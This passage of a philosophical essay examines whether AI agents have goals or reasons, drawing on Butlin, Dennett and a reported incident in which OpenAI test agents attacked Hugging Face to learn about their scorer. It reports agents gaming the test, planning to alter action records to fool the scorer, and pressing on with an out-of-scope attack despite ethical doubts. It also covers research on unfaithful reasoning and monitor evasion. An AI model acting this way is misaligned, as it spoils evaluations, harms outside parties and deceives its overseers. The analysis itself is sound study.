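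The agents' behavior after they found nothing useful gives some evidence about their goals. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the practice programs, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Overall activity on the attack also fell as the attack failed to produce anything useful about the scorer. But a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, so the overall fall is weak evidence about what they wanted.

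Some agents may not have had a definite goal in attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something interesting to share. An observer who has to choose the best-supported goal from a list can miss this, because every option is a goal.

### A sensible plan based on a mistake

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read the records, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting their codes. An observer who considered only how the scorer worked, and not what the agents believed about it, would find the attack a very wasteful way to pass the test and might conclude that they wanted something else, such as to damage Hugging Face.

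Teleology-in-perspective avoids this mistake. The observer can suppose that the scorer worked as the agents expected. Learning more about it would then have been useful for passing, so he can infer that they were trying to pass. He can also trace their expectation to a paper they had read about the test. Perner and Roessler describe this method for Max and his chocolate.

The observer may still see nothing good about passing. OpenAI ran the test to measure the models' abilities, and a false pass would have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". People can follow the plan easily because they know that a good mark can get a student into university, but nothing in the investigators' account suggests that a pass would have benefited the agents.

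Passing its own task was not every agent's overriding goal. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, to gather information for the others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but agreed after reasoning that its own chance of passing might already be close to zero. The goal of helping the group fits that choice better than the goal of passing its own task.

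This may have been kindness, a habit from training, or a tendency to treat other agents' requests as instructions. Some agents used the word "altruistic", but one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes required them to collaborate. The investigators did not examine the training, so they could not decide between these explanations.

### What a model's written reasoning is worth

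The figures for the agents' motives come from the text the agents wrote while they worked, which developers call a chain of thought. For Ada, the equivalent would be a notebook in which she wrote her plans before each action. Reading it could save an observer several days of watching, if the plans she wrote reflected her actual motives.

Experiments have found that a language model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and picked out the cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In most of these cases, the model's written reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint, so a reader couldn't have learned from it what had produced the answer.

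Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to do the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, by Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025), distinguishes reasoning that justifies an answer after the fact from reasoning that helps produce it. A model can more easily leave a hint out of a justification than carry out a long calculation or a plan with many steps without writing down something that shows what it is working toward.

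The agents at Hugging Face were carrying out long plans, which is one reason to take their written reasoning seriously. Another is that they wrote openly about cheating. Many wanted to alter the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found that they didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning. An agent using its reasoning to mislead would probably have left out the cheating.

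The reading stage also has weaknesses. The investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read very long transcripts, and had no time to check the labels for the 100 agents carefully. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The true share of agents that mainly wanted to understand the scorer could therefore differ noticeably from 60 per cent.

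A stated reason is most useful as a candidate goal to test. If an agent writes that it wants to understand the scorer, and that is its goal, it should stop looking once it has a full description of the scorer, whereas an agent that wants solutions should continue. Giving the description to some agents but not others, and comparing what they did next, would provide better evidence than anything they wrote. Stated reasons would still help by suggesting what to vary, which is often the hardest part of such a test.

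### Goals that come from a history of learning

So far the observer has only been trying to predict the agents. That is separate from whether an artificial agent has goals of its own, which Butlin thinks depends on how the agent learned.

He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets. An internal state that correlates with red pellets comes to cause the pecking, partly because of that correlation. Dretske therefore counts the pecking as an action.

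Butlin objects that this would also make AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, an agent. During training, AlexNet received a picture, produced a label, then received the correct label. It learned to respond to pictures of pandas in the way Dretske requires. But its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing in order to make another possible.

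Reinforcement learning is different because what the system does now affects the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each action, called *Q*. After each action it computes an error:

error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

Here *R* is the reward the agent has just received, *Q*(next) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and *Q*(now) is the estimated value of the action it has just taken. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

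Suppose a switch opens a gate, and taking the coin behind it earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. On the first try, pressing the switch earns nothing and its estimate stays at zero. Taking the coin gives an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the second try, pressing the switch gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0, or 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The program now assigns a positive value to pressing the switch, which earns no points itself, because it leads to the coin.

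On Butlin's view, a system is an agent with goals if it learned to act as it does through a process that is sensitive to what its actions lead to. Someone could record everything the Atari program does and use the kind of training AlexNet had to make a second program copy it. The copy would make the same moves, but on this view it would have no goals, because its training was not sensitive to what those moves led to. An observer who saw only the two programs playing could not tell which one had goals.

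Butlin also says that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their predictions in training do not affect what they see next. He says a chatbot could become an agent if it could predict how a user would reply and judge which replies were better. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents at Hugging Face. If OpenAI rewarded the model for success over many steps, those agents would probably meet his condition for agency.

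For Butlin, a goal sets a standard by which a system's actions succeed or fail, and the standard comes from the reward in training. On this account, the CoinRun agents had the goal of getting coins and were bad at it. Knowing that goal would not tell an observer what they were going to do, and anyone predicting their next move should assume that they would run to the right. Butlin says that his account isn't meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. It therefore can't settle whether such a system sees anything as a reason.

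### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system's history matters much less. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as rational. An observer works out what the system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player does this when she expects a computer opponent to save its queen, even though she knows nothing about its program. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail this way has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

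Dennett would treat the Atari program and its copy alike. In 1991 he argued against Dretske that it was unclear why a useful link between a system's states and its behaviour must come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats and some plants would count as agents, but he admits that the requirement needs more justification. His reply would not persuade Dennett, who was content to say that a thermostat has very simple beliefs.

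| System | Does it have goals, according to Butlin? | Does it have goals, according to Dennett? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, because it has not learned | Yes, in a very limited sense |
| Program that learned to play by reinforcement | Yes | Yes, if treating it as rational predicts it well |
| Copy trained to make the same moves | No | Yes, if treating it as rational predicts it well |

Dennett's method resembles the reason-based account in that the observer begins with what the system ought to want. This is easy to work out for an animal that needs food or a chess computer built to win. It was harder in the Hugging Face case. Given the purpose of the test, the agents ought to have wanted to use the specified flaw, or to give up if they couldn't. An observer who started from that assumption would have had to revise it after watching them.

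Rajcic and Søgaard say that much of the research on goals in AI follows a similar principle, that an observer may attribute intentions to a system when doing so helps to explain and predict it. They think a good prediction shows only how well the observer's model fits the system. Dennett would reply that having a goal consists only in fitting such a model well enough.

### What it would take to recognise a reason

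The reason-based account requires more than successful prediction. Besides Roessler and Perner's condition that the agent be aware of the fact, it seems natural to require that the agent in some way treat the fact as counting in favour of an action. The cooling system registers that the room is at 25 °C, but nothing in it treats the heat as a reason to act.

The Atari program comes a little closer, because its estimate of 2.25 for the switch depends on what the switch leads to and would fall if the coin disappeared. But the program can only work out how to get points, a goal its training supplies, and cannot evaluate whether points are worth having.

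The agents at Hugging Face could state considerations for and against an action. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One noted that the attack was out of scope, but then wrote that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and concluded that it should continue. If a person wrote this, we would say she had seen a reason to stop and given it too little weight.

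Whether an agent saw a consideration as a reason depends on whether the consideration could have changed what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely limited the agents' actions. They found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans or reporting the events to someone outside the group, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

There were exceptions. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email a researcher for access to data but worried that this might be manipulative, and asked the other agents for their consent. One of them objected on the same grounds, and the agent that had asked did not send the email.

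A defender of the reason-based account could see these exceptions as the beginnings of responding to reasons. A sceptic could say that the agents had learned from a great deal of human writing in which worries about manipulation come before a decision not to act, and were continuing the pattern. To test this, an experimenter could keep a request's wording the same and change a fact several steps away, so that sending an email would harm nobody in one version and expose a patient's records in the other. An agent that worked out the difference and acted on it would be responding to more than familiar phrases. It might still have learned only to predict what people count as a reason, and behaviour alone may not be enough to rule this out.

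### How people explain what robots do

People readily explain what artificial agents do by citing reasons, whether or not the agents actually have them. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), Sam Thellman and colleagues showed people pictures and descriptions of everyday actions by a human or a humanoid robot. People judged the human's and the robot's actions very similarly, including how intentional they were.

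In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle asked people to explain the actions of robots and humans. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including reasons, but used some kinds more or less often for robots. Peters relies on earlier research, led by Malle, on how people explain human actions.

These findings are about observers, and they don't show that robots have reasons or that people look for something good in a robot's goal. "The robot went to the kitchen because it wanted to find a cup" gives a reason in Malle's sense, but the speaker may have no view about whether a cup would be good for the robot. Most people would probably say it would be good for whoever asked for it. They would then be explaining the robot's errand by someone else's reason, much as the visitor did when he guessed the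 setting on the neighbours' dial.
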